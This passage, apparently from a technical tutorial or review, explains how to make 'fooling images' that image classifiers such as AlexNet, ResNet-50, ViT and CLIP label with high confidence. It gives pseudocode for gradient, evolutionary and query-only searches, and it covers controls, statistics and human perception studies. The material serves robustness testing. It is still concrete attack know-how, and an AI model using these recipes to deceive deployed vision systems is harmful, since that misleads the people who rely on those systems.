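Here μ controls how slowly old gradients fade, and the division gives every new gradient the same total size. In a test on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, every photograph started with the correct label. With a perturbation size of 80 on a scale of 0 to 255, 250 steps and μ = 0.8, the share that kept it ranged from about 65% for rescaled gradients without momentum to about 92% for signed steps with momentum. With μ = 1, both momentum methods reached 99%. With μ = 1.4, old gradients outweighed new ones, and the rescaled method fell to 51%.

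Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a follow-up with the same main title, enforces the distance with an outward projection. After each step, the algorithm does the following:

```
x′ ← clip(x′ − α · g, 0, 1)
d ← x′ − x
if ‖d‖ < ε:
    x′ ← x + ε · d / ‖d‖
```

Here g is the gradient of the loss for the correct label, with or without momentum, and ‖d‖ is the straight-line distance. If the image is at a distance of 4 from the photograph and the minimum is 8, the projection doubles every pixel's change. It therefore stretches a small first step to the minimum distance. The remaining steps search for an image, at that distance or farther, that the classifier confidently assigns the photograph's correct label.

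Projecting the image after clipping it can push pixels outside the valid range. Suppose a pixel has risen from 0.9 to 1.0, and the projection then doubles all the changes. The pixel becomes 1.1, which is not a valid value. Clipping again returns the pixel to 1.0 but may bring the whole image back inside the minimum distance. A tester should check that the final saved image has valid pixel values and still meets the minimum distance.

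With 60 steps, this method moved every CIFAR-10 image up to a distance of 16 while the classifier kept the correct label at near 100% confidence. That distance is a typical change of 0.29 in each of the image's 3,072 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a pilot, five people recognised only about 8% of the images at this distance. With only five steps, the success rate was 87.5%. When Borji used each of Nie's four variants to move images the same distance, about 8, the classifier kept the label at least 99.5% of the time with every variant. The differences Nie and colleagues found between the step rules therefore probably come mostly from how far each rule moved the image.

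This attack is easier in one respect than reaching a new class, because the photograph already has the wanted label. The search only has to keep that label, while a search from noise usually has to raise the wanted class's score above those of other classes first. Success therefore doesn't show that the attacker could make the classifier assign any class to any image. The attacker can still choose the label by starting from a photograph that has it.

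The finished image may also retain traces of the photograph. In Borji's CIFAR-10 tests, a texture-similarity score fell to zero by a distance of 5, but an edge-matching score, on which 1 is a perfect match, was still 0.31 at a distance of 16. An image made from pure noise has no leftover outline that could explain its label.

### What the finished image looks like

The basic procedure changes each pixel value according to its own gradient and does nothing to keep neighbouring pixels similar, so with a standard network the result looks like static. An attacker who wants a different appearance can restrict the perturbation or change how it grows.

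Nguyen and colleagues tried several penalties, repeating earlier work in which other researchers had wanted recognisable pictures of each class and had obtained dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. One was weight decay, a penalty on large values, which they applied by multiplying the difference between the image and the dataset mean by 0.99 at every step. The contribution from any one step halves in about 69 steps, so only a pattern that the gradient keeps renewing can survive. The images became more recognisable, and the average confidence fell to 98.6%.

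In another version, they used a weaker decay, blurred the image slightly after each step and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. Blurring removes fine patterns much faster than broad ones. If a blur gives each pixel 80% of its own value plus 10% of each of its left and right neighbours' values, stripes one pixel wide keep 60% of their contrast after one pass and 0.6% after ten. A smooth wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 98.5% after one pass and 86% after ten. The gradient can restore the fine stripes after each blur only if the stripes raise the target's probability enough to make up for the loss.

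Finally, Nguyen and colleagues lowered the step size and blurred more heavily. The decay and the blur act at full strength however short the step is, so smaller steps make both penalties stronger relative to the gradient step. Some of the images were clearer, but for many classes the confidence never reached 99%. A tester who uses these penalties should not treat a failure to reach the threshold as evidence that the classifier is robust, since the penalties may have caused the failure.

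Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable pictures by changing how the search represents an image. They built each image from many layers of different resolution, from a single coloured cell to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(P₁ + … + P₂₂₄)

where P₁ to P₂₂₄ are the layers, each enlarged to full size before the addition. The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every pixel value of x is between 0 and 1 without clipping. The search increased the cosine similarity between the image and a written description in CLIP.

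The finest layer could produce any image by itself, so this representation still allows static, but broad shapes grow faster. For example, if one cell in a coarse layer covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels, enlarging the layer copies the cell's value to all 64 pixels, so the cell's gradient is the sum of theirs. If all 64 gradients are equal, the cell moves 64 times as far as a single pixel would. If half are positive and half are negative, all of the same size, they cancel and the cell does not move.

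Fort and Whitaker also averaged the gradient at every step over 32 copies of the image, each with added noise and shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction. A pattern that works only in one exact position contributes little to this average. They ran 100 steps and used three CLIP models at once, although they found one was enough.

In their comparison of methods, adjusting the pixels directly gave patterns that looked like noise. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers as well produced recognisable scenes, such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland. The power of these images across spatial frequencies resembled that of natural photographs, whereas Salvatore and colleagues found a nearly flat spectrum for standard networks.

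Fort and Whitaker conclude that classifiers and similar models encode much more about how things look than their noise-like inputs suggest. The pictures support this for CLIP, but some CLIP models worked poorly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker also compared methods using example images, without measuring how often the images were recognized. CLIP learned from captions, so a network trained on ten or a thousand fixed classes may not give equally good pictures.

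This result suggests that a fooling image looks like static partly because of how the attacker searched for it. The same model can accept both static and a recognisable picture as "a volcano", and which one appears depends on the attacker's method. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly attributed the regular patterns in some of Nguyen's images to the search procedure. A test of whether a classifier accepts noise should let the pixels vary independently.

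### Common failures

**Vanishing gradients.** If the target's logit is 20 below the highest one, the target's probability is about two in a billion, and so is the slope of that probability. An attacker who follows it with plain gradient steps will barely move. The log-probability avoids this, provided that the program computes it directly from the logits:

ln pₜ = zₜ − ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

A program that computes the softmax and then takes its logarithm can still fail. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, if two logits differ by more than about 104, the smaller one's probability rounds to zero, which has no logarithm.

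When a search starts from a photograph, the classifier may already give the correct label a probability of 99.99%, where the slope of the log-probability is only 0.0001 and plain gradient steps are tiny. Signed or rescaled steps solve this problem because their size doesn't depend on the length of the gradient.

Some networks have gradients that give little useful guidance, which is called gradient masking. Salvatore and colleagues left these networks out of their study because the search would have needed far more computation. Among the 18 networks they kept, the search still failed for 2 of the 180 combinations of network and class, one with a dog as the target and the other with a horse. They sometimes needed Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each pixel using recent gradients, to fool CLIP, and sometimes had to add noise or momentum for the more robust classifiers. A failed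 run with one optimiser is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will reject every noise image.

When a pixel is already at 0 and the gradient step would make it darker, clipping cancels the change. This matters most when the attacker starts from a black or white image. In the ten-class linear example, about half the weights are negative, so an attacker who starts from black can use only the other half of the pixels. If all the logits are equal at the start, each usable pixel value must rise by 0.286 to reach 90% confidence, compared with a change of 0.143 when every pixel can move in either direction.

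The tanh formula avoids clipping, but it makes pixels change more slowly near black and white. At a pixel value of 0.99, the same change in the layers has about one twenty-fifth of the effect it has at mid-grey. The formula also cannot produce exact black or white, because they would require infinite values in the layers.

A simpler mistake is to clip on the wrong scale. Many networks first subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 after that conversion can remove valid pixel values and keep invalid ones. The attacker should clip the image before the conversion and treat the conversion as part of the classifier.

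**Saving at 8 bits.** An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) says that the perturbation in a famous altered picture of a panda is smaller than one level, so a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the picture, describe the change as the size of one level. A photograph's values start exactly on the levels, so if the program rounds to the nearest level, saving erases any change smaller than half a level (1/510) and turns a slightly larger one into a full level.

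Rounding does less harm to an attack that starts from noise if the attacker draws the starting values from a continuous range. These values lie at random positions between the levels, so even a very small change pushes some of them across a rounding boundary. Rounding then acts like extra random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0011. In the linear example, suppose the attacker changes each of the 3,072 values by only 0.0002, a twentieth of a level. The changes all push the logit the same way, but the rounding errors mostly cancel, so rounding typically shifts the logit by only about a tenth of the attacker's gain. Rounding would erase the same changes to a photograph, because its values start exactly on the levels.

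A real network may respond less evenly, and even a small drop in confidence matters because the basic procedure stops as soon as the confidence reaches the threshold. An image at 90.1% can easily fall below 90% after rounding. The attacker can prevent this by taking the gradient steps on a full-precision copy and applying the stopping rule to a rounded copy, so that the search ends only when the image to be saved passes.

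## Making the example from queries alone

An attacker with only query access cannot compute the input gradient, but can change the image at random, submit it, and keep the change if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises. In the linear example, a random change to all 3,072 values at once failed because its helpful and harmful parts cancelled. Testing changes one by one and discarding the harmful ones avoids this cancellation, but takes many more queries.

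### One champion per class

Nguyen and colleagues made most of their fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm, a search that copies images, alters the copies at random (mutation) and keeps the ones that score best. Their version, MAP-Elites, works on all classes at once and stores a champion for each, the image that has scored the highest confidence for that class so far.

```
fill the archive with random images
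repeat:
    x ← copy of a champion chosen at random
    x ← mutate(x)
    p ← classifier's confidence in every class, given x
    for each class k:
        if p[k] > best[k]:
            champion[k] ← x
            best[k] ← p[k]
```

A mutated image can replace the champion of any class, whichever class its parent came from. If the classifier returns scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the attacker can therefore test each image against every champion with a single query. Nguyen and colleagues say that evolving images for one class at a time gave similar results, but they did not publish the data.

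The effect of a mutation depends on how the program stores the image. The direct encoding stores every pixel value separately, so an ImageNet image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 196,608 numbers for hue, saturation and brightness. All of them start as uniform random values, so the search begins from noise. A mutation selects each number with a probability that starts at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations, then shifts the selected numbers by random amounts. A generation is one round of mutating and scoring a batch of images.

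The other encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that draws the image. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and returns its brightness or colour. Each node applies a simple function such as a sine or a Gaussian. A Gaussian has the same value at −x as at x, so feeding x through one gives a picture with left-right symmetry. A sine of y gives bands that repeat from top to bottom. Mutations change the network's weights, connections and functions, and one mutation can alter every pixel in a coordinated way. The networks start with no hidden nodes and gain them over time, so simple patterns come first.

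CPPNs can draw recognisable objects. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved pictures of some by choosing the images they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these pictures was often related to the name the visitor had given them. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that using a classifier to choose the images would also produce recognisable pictures.

### What evolution found on digits and photographs

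The MNIST experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional classifier with an error rate of 0.94%. With the direct encoding, every run produced unrecognisable static for all ten digits in fewer than 50 generations, and LeNet classified these images as the chosen digits with 99.99% confidence. CPPN images reached the same confidence after a few generations and had more structure. Images labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

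On ImageNet, directly encoded images reached a median AlexNet confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% in only 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues averaged each score over ten crops of the image, including mirrored ones, so a pattern that worked in only one position would have scored badly.

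Some of the CPPN images are borderline cases that make sense only to viewers who know the target class. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the "baseball" image has red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated element, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly, so at least some of the repetition was there because it raised that confidence.

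Both encodings worked poorly for some classes, and CPPN images did worst on dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their experiments cannot separate. ImageNet has many dog and cat classes with shared features, which may make it hard to raise one breed's score without also raising the scores of similar breeds. The network was also trained on many images of dogs and cats, which may have made it harder to fool about them.

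The CPPN search was also run against the average score of three different networks. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, and 231 classes had an image that scored 90% or more. An attacker can therefore search against a combined score just as they would against a single network's score.

### A few pixels on a plain canvas

*Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2020) introduces "sparse fooling images", which are a single colour apart from a few altered pixels. The researchers wanted images without even the stitching or the orange patch. The journal version is titled *Sparse fooling images* (2023).

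Their query-based search is differential evolution. A candidate is a list of the altered pixels, with a position and a colour for each one. The search starts with s random candidates and then repeats the following steps T times:

1. For candidate i, it picks three other candidates, a, b and c, at random and forms a trial v = a + 0.5(b − c).
2. It paints the pixels in v onto the plain canvas and submits the image.
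3. If the target's confidence is higher than for candidate i, the trial replaces that candidate.

For example, if a, b and c place a pixel in columns 10, 20 and 14, the trial places it in column 13. The steps are large while the candidates are far apart and shrink as the candidates gather around a good solution, so nobody has to set a step size by hand.

On CIFAR-10, Kumano and colleagues used 500 candidates and 3,000 rounds, or 1.5 million queries per image. The table gives the average confidence in percent for images with five altered pixels, about 0.5% of the image, with the confidence for the bare canvas in brackets. VGG16 is a convolutional network with 16 layers.

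| Target | VGG16, black canvas | VGG16, blue canvas | ResNet-50, black canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 99 (0) | 99 (95) | 99 (8) |
| Car | 99 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Bird | 99 (0) | 98 (2) | 88 (5) |
| Cat | 99 (62) | 37 (0) | 97 (13) |
| Deer | 99 (0) | 4 (0) | 96 (65) |
| Dog | 99 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Frog | 99 (35) | 0 (0) | 11 (0) |
| Horse | 99 (0) | 0 (0) | 67 (0) |
| Ship | 99 (0) | 98 (1) | 34 (5) |
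| Truck | 99 (0) | 0 (0) | 8 (0) |

The control here is the canvas without the added pixels, just as plain noise is the control for computed noise. VGG16 already gives a plain blue square a score of 95% for "plane", so adding five pixels changes the result very little. On a black square, five pixels raise the score for "plane" from 0% to 99%. Both networks classified only about 80% of ordinary test photographs correctly, which is low for CIFAR-10, so better-trained networks might respond differently.

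The zeros do not prove that the classifier is safe on a blue canvas. Differential evolution failed to produce a blue "car" for VGG16 even with 125 altered pixels, but a white-box method from the same study succeeded by matching the network's internal response to a real photograph of a car. That method altered many pixels, and whether five are enough is still unknown.

Kumano and colleagues also proved when such images exist for simple models. Take a linear classifier with two classes and no bias term, and let dᵢ be the target's weight on pixel value i minus the other class's weight. On a black canvas, with values between 0 and 1, k altered values can reach confidence M exactly when

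ln(M / (1 − M)) ≤ sum of the k largest positive dᵢ

For 90% confidence, the left side is 2.2. If every positive difference were 0.01, the attacker would have to alter 220 values. Five colour pixels have only 15 values, so the differences would have to average about 0.15. Kumano and colleagues argue that almost all linear classifiers meet the condition, but they use pixel values up to 255, which multiplies the right side by 255. This weakens their argument because a classifier trained on that scale would usually have much smaller weights.

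ImageNet was much harder. With 500 candidates and 500 rounds, almost no image with five altered pixels fooled ResNet-50, and dogs and cats were again among the hardest classes to target. Kumano and colleagues did find one grey image with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence, but the search took 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds, or 30 million queries.

### One random value at a time

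Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, dropped both the population of images and the limit on altered pixels. Their search holds one image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps the change if the target's confidence rises. Here f gives the classifier's probabilities, t is the target class and T is the number of queries:

```
x ← black image
p ← f(x)[t]
repeat T times:
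    pick a pixel (i, j) and a colour channel c at random
    x′ ← copy of x
    x′[c, i, j] ← random value between 0 and 1
    p′ ← f(x′)[t]
    if p′ > p:
        x ← x′
        p ← p′
return x
```

The linear example shows how this replaces the gradient. Suppose the ten logits are equal on a black canvas. Brightening a value raises the target's confidence if its weight is +0.01 and lowers it if its weight is −0.01. The search keeps a change only if the confidence rises, so each query tests the sign of one weight. About half the weights are positive and the average new value is 0.5, so an early query gains 0.01 × ½ × 0.5 = 0.0025 on average. The gains shrink as the search returns to values it has already brightened. Reaching the required 4.39 takes about 2,200 queries, whereas an attacker with white-box access needs the gradient only once.

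When the search starts from a canvas of uniform random values, a new value moves in the helpful direction half the time, and the average change is a third of the range. The early gain is therefore only 0.01 × ½ × ⅓ = 0.0017 per query, and the search needs about 3,400 queries.

Gupta and colleagues saw the same order on real networks. SPOOF worked best from a black canvas, somewhat more slowly from a white one, and worst from random pixels. It could still reach high confidence from random pixels, where ResNet-50 was the hardest network to fool and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches, was the easiest. The linear example explains only part of this, because it predicts no difference between black and white canvases.

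The random canvas is the relevant case for testing whether a classifier accepts noise. A SPOOF image made from a black canvas is mostly black with scattered coloured dots, so it does not look like static. An image made from a random canvas would keep most of its static, because 50,000 random picks leave about 72% of the 150,528 colour values untouched.

On MNIST, SPOOF started from a blank canvas and reached 99.68% confidence on LeNet within 500 queries, about an eighth as many as the evolutionary searches used. It changed 21% of the canvas, or about 165 pixels.

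### Counting the queries

For ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues compared SPOOF with their own versions of both evolutionary searches. In the original settings, each generation has 400 images. The CPPN search runs for 5,000 generations, so it submits

400 × 5,000 = 2,000,000 images

Dividing by 1,000 classes gives 2,000 queries per class. The pixel search runs for 20,000 generations, which gives 8,000 queries per class. SPOOF had 50,000 queries per class. To compare the methods fairly, Gupta and colleagues also ran both evolutionary searches with 1,000 images per generation for 50,000 generations, which gives the same number of queries per class as SPOOF.

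In the table, confidence is the median over the 1,000 target classes, and runtime is the time for one experiment on Nvidia H200 graphics processors.

| Classifier | Search | Queries per class | Confidence (%) | Classes fooled (%) | Pixels changed (%) | Runtime (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 2,000 | 90.81 | 93.44 | 100 | 2.81 |
| AlexNet | CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15 | 98.72 | 100 | 73.80 |
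| AlexNet | Pixels | 8,000 | 25.89 | 65.40 | 100 | 0.42 |
| AlexNet | Pixels, extended | 50,000 | 99.91 | 99.14 | 100 | 1.92 |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85 | 89.12 | 2.35 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 2,000 | 51.62 | 87.00 | 100 | 2.84 |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 81.82 | 97.12 | 100 | 75.28 |
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 8,000 | 28.67 | 81.34 | 100 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Pixels, extended | 50,000 | 79.51 | 96.44 | 100 | 3.06 |
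| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 98.02 | 96.04 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 2,000 | 79.48 | 93.94 | 100 | 2.83 |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 92.41 | 99.68 | 100 | 77.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pixels | 8,000 | 95.08 | 100.00 | 100 | 1.53 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pixels, extended | 50,000 | 99.49 | 100.00 | 100 | 6.39 |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 99.61 | 100.00 | 3.62 | 1.65 |

SPOOF reaches 96.85% on AlexNet, against 25.89% for pixel evolution at its original settings, but it used more than six times as many queries. At equal query budgets, SPOOF has the lowest confidence of the three searches on AlexNet and fools the fewest classes. On ResNet-50 its median confidence is 16 points above the next best, and on ViT-B/16 it is level with pixel evolution. Its consistent advantage is that it changes few pixels.

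Gupta and colleagues define "classes fooled" as the share of target classes successfully fooled within the budget, but they set no minimum confidence. On AlexNet, the original pixel search fooled 65.40% of classes, although the median final confidence across all classes was only about 26%. A class therefore probably counts as fooled once the target is the classifier's top label. Many of these successes would not count at an acceptance threshold of 0.9. The medians also hide the classes on which a search did badly.

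The runtimes are a poor guide to attacks on a remote service. On AlexNet, the extended CPPN search took about 370 times as long as SPOOF for the same number of queries, so the extra time went into running the search, such as redrawing every image from its small network. Gupta and colleagues describe SPOOF as needing orders of magnitude less computation, which holds against the extended CPPN runs on the researchers' own hardware. But an attacker charged for each query would pay the same for either method at these settings.

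The number of queries per class can mislead, because MAP-Elites shares each query among all the classes. SPOOF's median confidence on ViT-B/16 reached 95% after 13,700 queries per class, while pixel evolution got there with 8,000 or fewer. For an attacker who wants images for all 1,000 classes, pixel evolution took fewer queries. An attacker who wants only one class can run SPOOF for that class with 13,700 queries, whereas pixel evolution's 8,000 is one class's share of a run that submitted eight million images. Evolving images for one class alone might take far fewer than eight million queries, but the table gives no figure for it.

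The number of altered pixels also matters when comparing SPOOF with differential evolution. The five-pixel search that failed on ResNet-50 had 500 × 500 = 250,000 queries per image, five times SPOOF's budget. SPOOF succeeded by changing about 630 pixels, or 1.25% of the image. More queries might not have helped the five-pixel search, since there may be no five-pixel image that a classifier accepts as a given class.

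### Pixel noise on ImageNet after all

Nguyen and colleagues reported a median confidence of 21.59% for static on ImageNet, which made high-confidence static look rare. The new runs with the original settings confirmed that result, with a median of 25.89%. But when the number of queries per class was raised from 8,000 to 50,000, the median on the same type of network rose to 99.91%, slightly above that of the extended CPPN search. The earlier search therefore failed mostly because it used too few queries.

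The mutation schedule may have contributed. With the original settings, a mutation at the start changes about 19,660 of the 196,608 numbers. After 15,000 generations, the selection probability has halved 15 times, and a mutation changes only 0.6 numbers on average. Most copies are then identical to their parents, so the last quarter of the run could achieve very little.

CPPN images still have an advantage when queries are scarce. On AlexNet they reached 90.81%, while pixel noise reached only 25.89% with four times as many queries. But the advantage depends on the network. On ViT-B/16, pixel noise did better in both the original and the extended runs. On ResNet-50, even the extended pixel search reached a median of only 79.51%, so a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected its images for more than half the classes.

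### The same search on other inputs and newer models

Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, applied SPOOF's rule to computer programs instead of images. They used nine-instruction programs from the simulation system Avida, with each instruction drawn from a set of 26. An earlier exhaustive search had found that 36,171 of the 5.43 trillion possible programs of this length copy themselves. Because the correct answer is known for every input, nobody has to judge whether a result is recognisable.

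A small neural network learned to identify self-copying programs with 99.97% accuracy on a balanced test set. The greedy search then changed one instruction at a time. Within 150 queries, it found programs that the network rated as self-copying with 100% confidence, but none of them could copy themselves.

Gupta and Adami also compared several search rules on this network with the same limit of 300 queries. The figures are the highest confidence, in percent, found in each run, averaged over all runs.

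| Search rule | Start: one instruction repeated | Start: random program |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: keep only improvements | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Population of 30, breed from the best fifth | 98.32 | 99.26 |
| Population of 30, breed from winners of small contests | 75.80 | 87.27 |
| Keep improvements and some worse changes | 47.00 | 43.09 |
| Random walk: keep every change | 28.70 | 19.30 |

The random walk and the greedy search make the same changes and use the same number of queries, so the gap between their results comes from selection. A tester can run the same control on an image classifier.

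The greedy search can get stuck when no single change raises the score, and an average can hide this. Against a larger network, the search from repeated instructions averaged 92.31% confidence, or 24/26, which would fit two of the 26 starting programs getting stuck near zero in every run. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were the hardest to fool, at 40.76% and 74.53% for the two kinds of start. Some of that confidence was correct, because the greedy search against them also found real self-copying programs in 13% and 26% of runs.

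These programs are only loosely comparable to noise images. Most of those found against the original network differed from a program that really copies itself in three or four of nine instructions, while static is far from any photograph. The classifier also had only two classes.

The evidence on newer image classifiers is more indirect. ViT-B/16 was the newest network in the SPOOF tests, and Gupta and colleagues call it arguably the current state of the art, although its design was about five years old by then. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-free search to look for pictures that two networks would assign to different classes. They tested four adversarially trained networks, including two newer designs, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, with nearly 200 million weights each. The search adjusted 130 numbers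 that control an image generator and submitted at most 11,000 images per run, in up to 500 rounds of 22.

The search found enough such pictures for all six pairs of networks, but they are not fooling examples. People classified them consistently, and the selection rule required only that each network score its own target above the other's, with no minimum confidence. The study by Reznik and colleagues shows that an attacker can still steer an image against newer networks using scores alone. It does not show how many queries an attacker would need to make one of these networks accept static, because it searched only 130 settings of an image generator, a much smaller problem than searching 150,528 free pixel values.

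### What the classifier must reveal

All of these searches depend on confidence scores, which is why Kumano and colleagues call their setting "semi-black-box". Changing one pixel almost never changes the top label, so SPOOF has nothing to compare if a service returns only labels. A service that returns only its five most probable classes poses a similar problem, because a target chosen from 1,000 classes will usually be missing from the list at the start. Rounded scores can hide the small early gains, and a limit on queries can end the search before it succeeds. The SPOOF tests faced none of these obstacles. The researchers ran the classifiers on their own processors, saw the full scores and submitted 50 million images in each experiment.

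## Checking that an attempt has succeeded

To check whether an attempt has succeeded, the tester looks at the classifier's response, compares it with the response to plain noise, repeats the attempt enough times to estimate a success rate, and asks people what they see in the image. If the attacker would make the image using one model and use it against another, the tester should also measure how well it transfers.

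New-label and same-label attacks need separate records. In a new-label attack, the attacker starts from noise or a blank image and searches for an image that the classifier assigns to a target class. In a same-label attack, such as those of Borji and of Nie and colleagues, the attacker destroys a photograph while the classifier still gives it the correct label.

### The classifier's response

An image succeeds if the classifier ranks the target class first and its confidence in that class reaches the real system's threshold. The tester should record the confidence in the target, not the highest confidence in any class. When Nie and colleagues stopped their same-label search on Inception-v3 after 100 steps, the network was often wrong even where its confidence was high. It labelled what was left of a carton and of a dog "tray". A tester who logged only the highest confidence could count such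 images as successes.

A test over many target classes also needs a summary, and the choice of summary can change the result. The table gives results, in percent, from the ImageNet searches of Gupta and colleagues. The CPPN and pixel searches shown used the original settings.

| Classifier | Search | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.81 | 76.74 | 93.44 |
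| AlexNet | Pixels | 25.89 | 37.83 | 65.40 |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85 | 75.42 | 89.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61 | 99.41 | 100.00 |

SPOOF's median on AlexNet is 96.85%, but its mean is 75.42%. Half of the 1,000 classes are at or above the median, so the other half must average between 51% and 54% to give that mean.

The two figures also limit how many classes can pass a threshold of 0.9. At least half pass, because the median is above 90%. No more than 84% can pass, because a larger share at 90% or higher would lift the mean above 75.42% even if every other class were at zero. So at least 5% of the classes must count as fooled in the table but fail at 0.9. (These limits are approximate, since the published figures combine five runs.)

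SPOOF also does better than the CPPN search on AlexNet by the median, but the CPPN search does better by the mean and by the share of classes fooled, and it used a twenty-fifth of the queries per class. On ViT-B/16 the choice of measure hardly matters, because SPOOF brought nearly every class close to 100%. For someone who runs a real system, the most useful figure is the share of target classes that reach the system's own threshold, which neither the median nor the mean gives.

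In a same-label attack, the tester counts photographs instead of target classes, and should include only those that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Borji did this, as did Nie and colleagues.

### Plain noise as the control

The control for a search that starts from noise is a set of fresh noise images with the same range and spread of pixel values as the start image. If the search draws each starting value uniformly between 0 and 1, the control values should also span that range, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The classifier may respond differently to noise confined to a narrow band around mid-grey.

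If the search alters a photograph, the control is a random change of the same size to the same photograph. Borji made one for every attacked image by drawing Gaussian noise, rescaling it to the same straight-line distance as the computed change, adding it to the photograph and clipping the result to the valid range. Clipping after rescaling makes the control somewhat weaker than intended, because a pixel at 0.9 that should rise by 0.3 stops at 1.0. A tester should measure the distance again after clipping and increase the noise until it matches that of the computed change.

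Borji showed these controls to people and to other networks, but not to the attacked network. The comparison can therefore show whether a computed change hides the picture better than random noise, but not whether the attacked network would also have kept its label under random noise.

Shuffling the pixels of a finished image is another control. It preserves every pixel value, and so the exact range and spread, but destroys the arrangement. If the classifier still assigns the shuffled image to the target class with high confidence, the label did not depend on the computed arrangement.

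The control should also test as many images as the search does. SPOOF submitted 50,000 images per class and kept the best result. If one plain noise image in 10,000 would pass as the target, a set of 50,000 would contain at least one success with a probability of 99.3%, so a comparison with only 100 plain images would give the search too much credit. The tester should compare the two results class by class, because a classifier may often accept plain noise as a frog but never as a truck, as Goodfellow and colleagues found.

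### How many attempts

Suppose that a search succeeds with probability p each time someone runs it. The chance that n independent runs all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no success in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 0.049, and a higher rate would make it smaller. A tester who sees no success in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit after n failures and no successes is roughly 3/n, which gives about 3% for 100 failures and 0.1% for 3,000. With one success in 300 runs, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

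Each run needs its own random start to count as a separate trial. The 50,000 queries of one SPOOF run count as one trial, because each image is nearly a copy of the one before it. Several crops of one finished image also count as one trial.

If the tester picks a target class at random for each run, the limit applies to the average over all classes. An average success rate of 1% over 1,000 classes could mean that the search always succeeds for ten of them and never for the rest. A small sample of classes can easily miss such exceptions. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved static for AlexNet, 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image at 99% confidence or more. A random sample of 20 classes would have had about a 40% chance of including none of the 45.

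The limit applies only to the procedure that the tester ran, with the same settings and the same number of steps or queries. Changing the number of steps alone can turn a failure into a success. When Nie and colleagues ran their same-label tests on Inception-v3, plain signed steps kept the correct label for about 81% of photographs after 250 steps and 97% after 400, so most of the failures at 250 steps did not show that the classifier was resistant. Most failures of the pixel search on AlexNet also disappeared when Gupta and colleagues allowed more queries. A report of 300 failures should therefore state the search, the start image, the number of steps or queries and the threshold. If the system has a defence, the search should also account for it.

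### Whether people see anything

Nguyen and colleagues described their images as unrecognisable without testing this on viewers. Zhou and Firestone (2019) did test it, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, with 1,800 people recruited online for eight experiments. Five used Nguyen's images, and the other three used altered digits, photographs and 3D objects.

In most of the experiments, Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess the answers. One group saw 48 patterned CPPN images, each with the network's label and a random label from another image. They chose the network's label 74% of the time. Other groups chose between the network's first and second choices, or picked from all 48 labels. One group was asked "What is this?", with no mention of a machine, and picked from the 48 labels. People also saw sets of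 eight images that looked like television static and chose the one in each set that best matched a label and five photographs of that class.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was 88% in the first test with 48 labels and 90% in the second. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to this measure. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses gets one match on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. Half of the people with exactly one match were counted too. By this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in the two tests matched the network on half or more of the images.

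The table shows both measures, in percent. The last column is an added calculation that corrects the mean agreement for guessing.

| Task | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, network's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 | 48 |
| Patterned images, network's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 | 23 |
| Patterned images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 | 8 |
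| Patterned images, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 8 |
| Static, choose one of eight images | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 | 19 |

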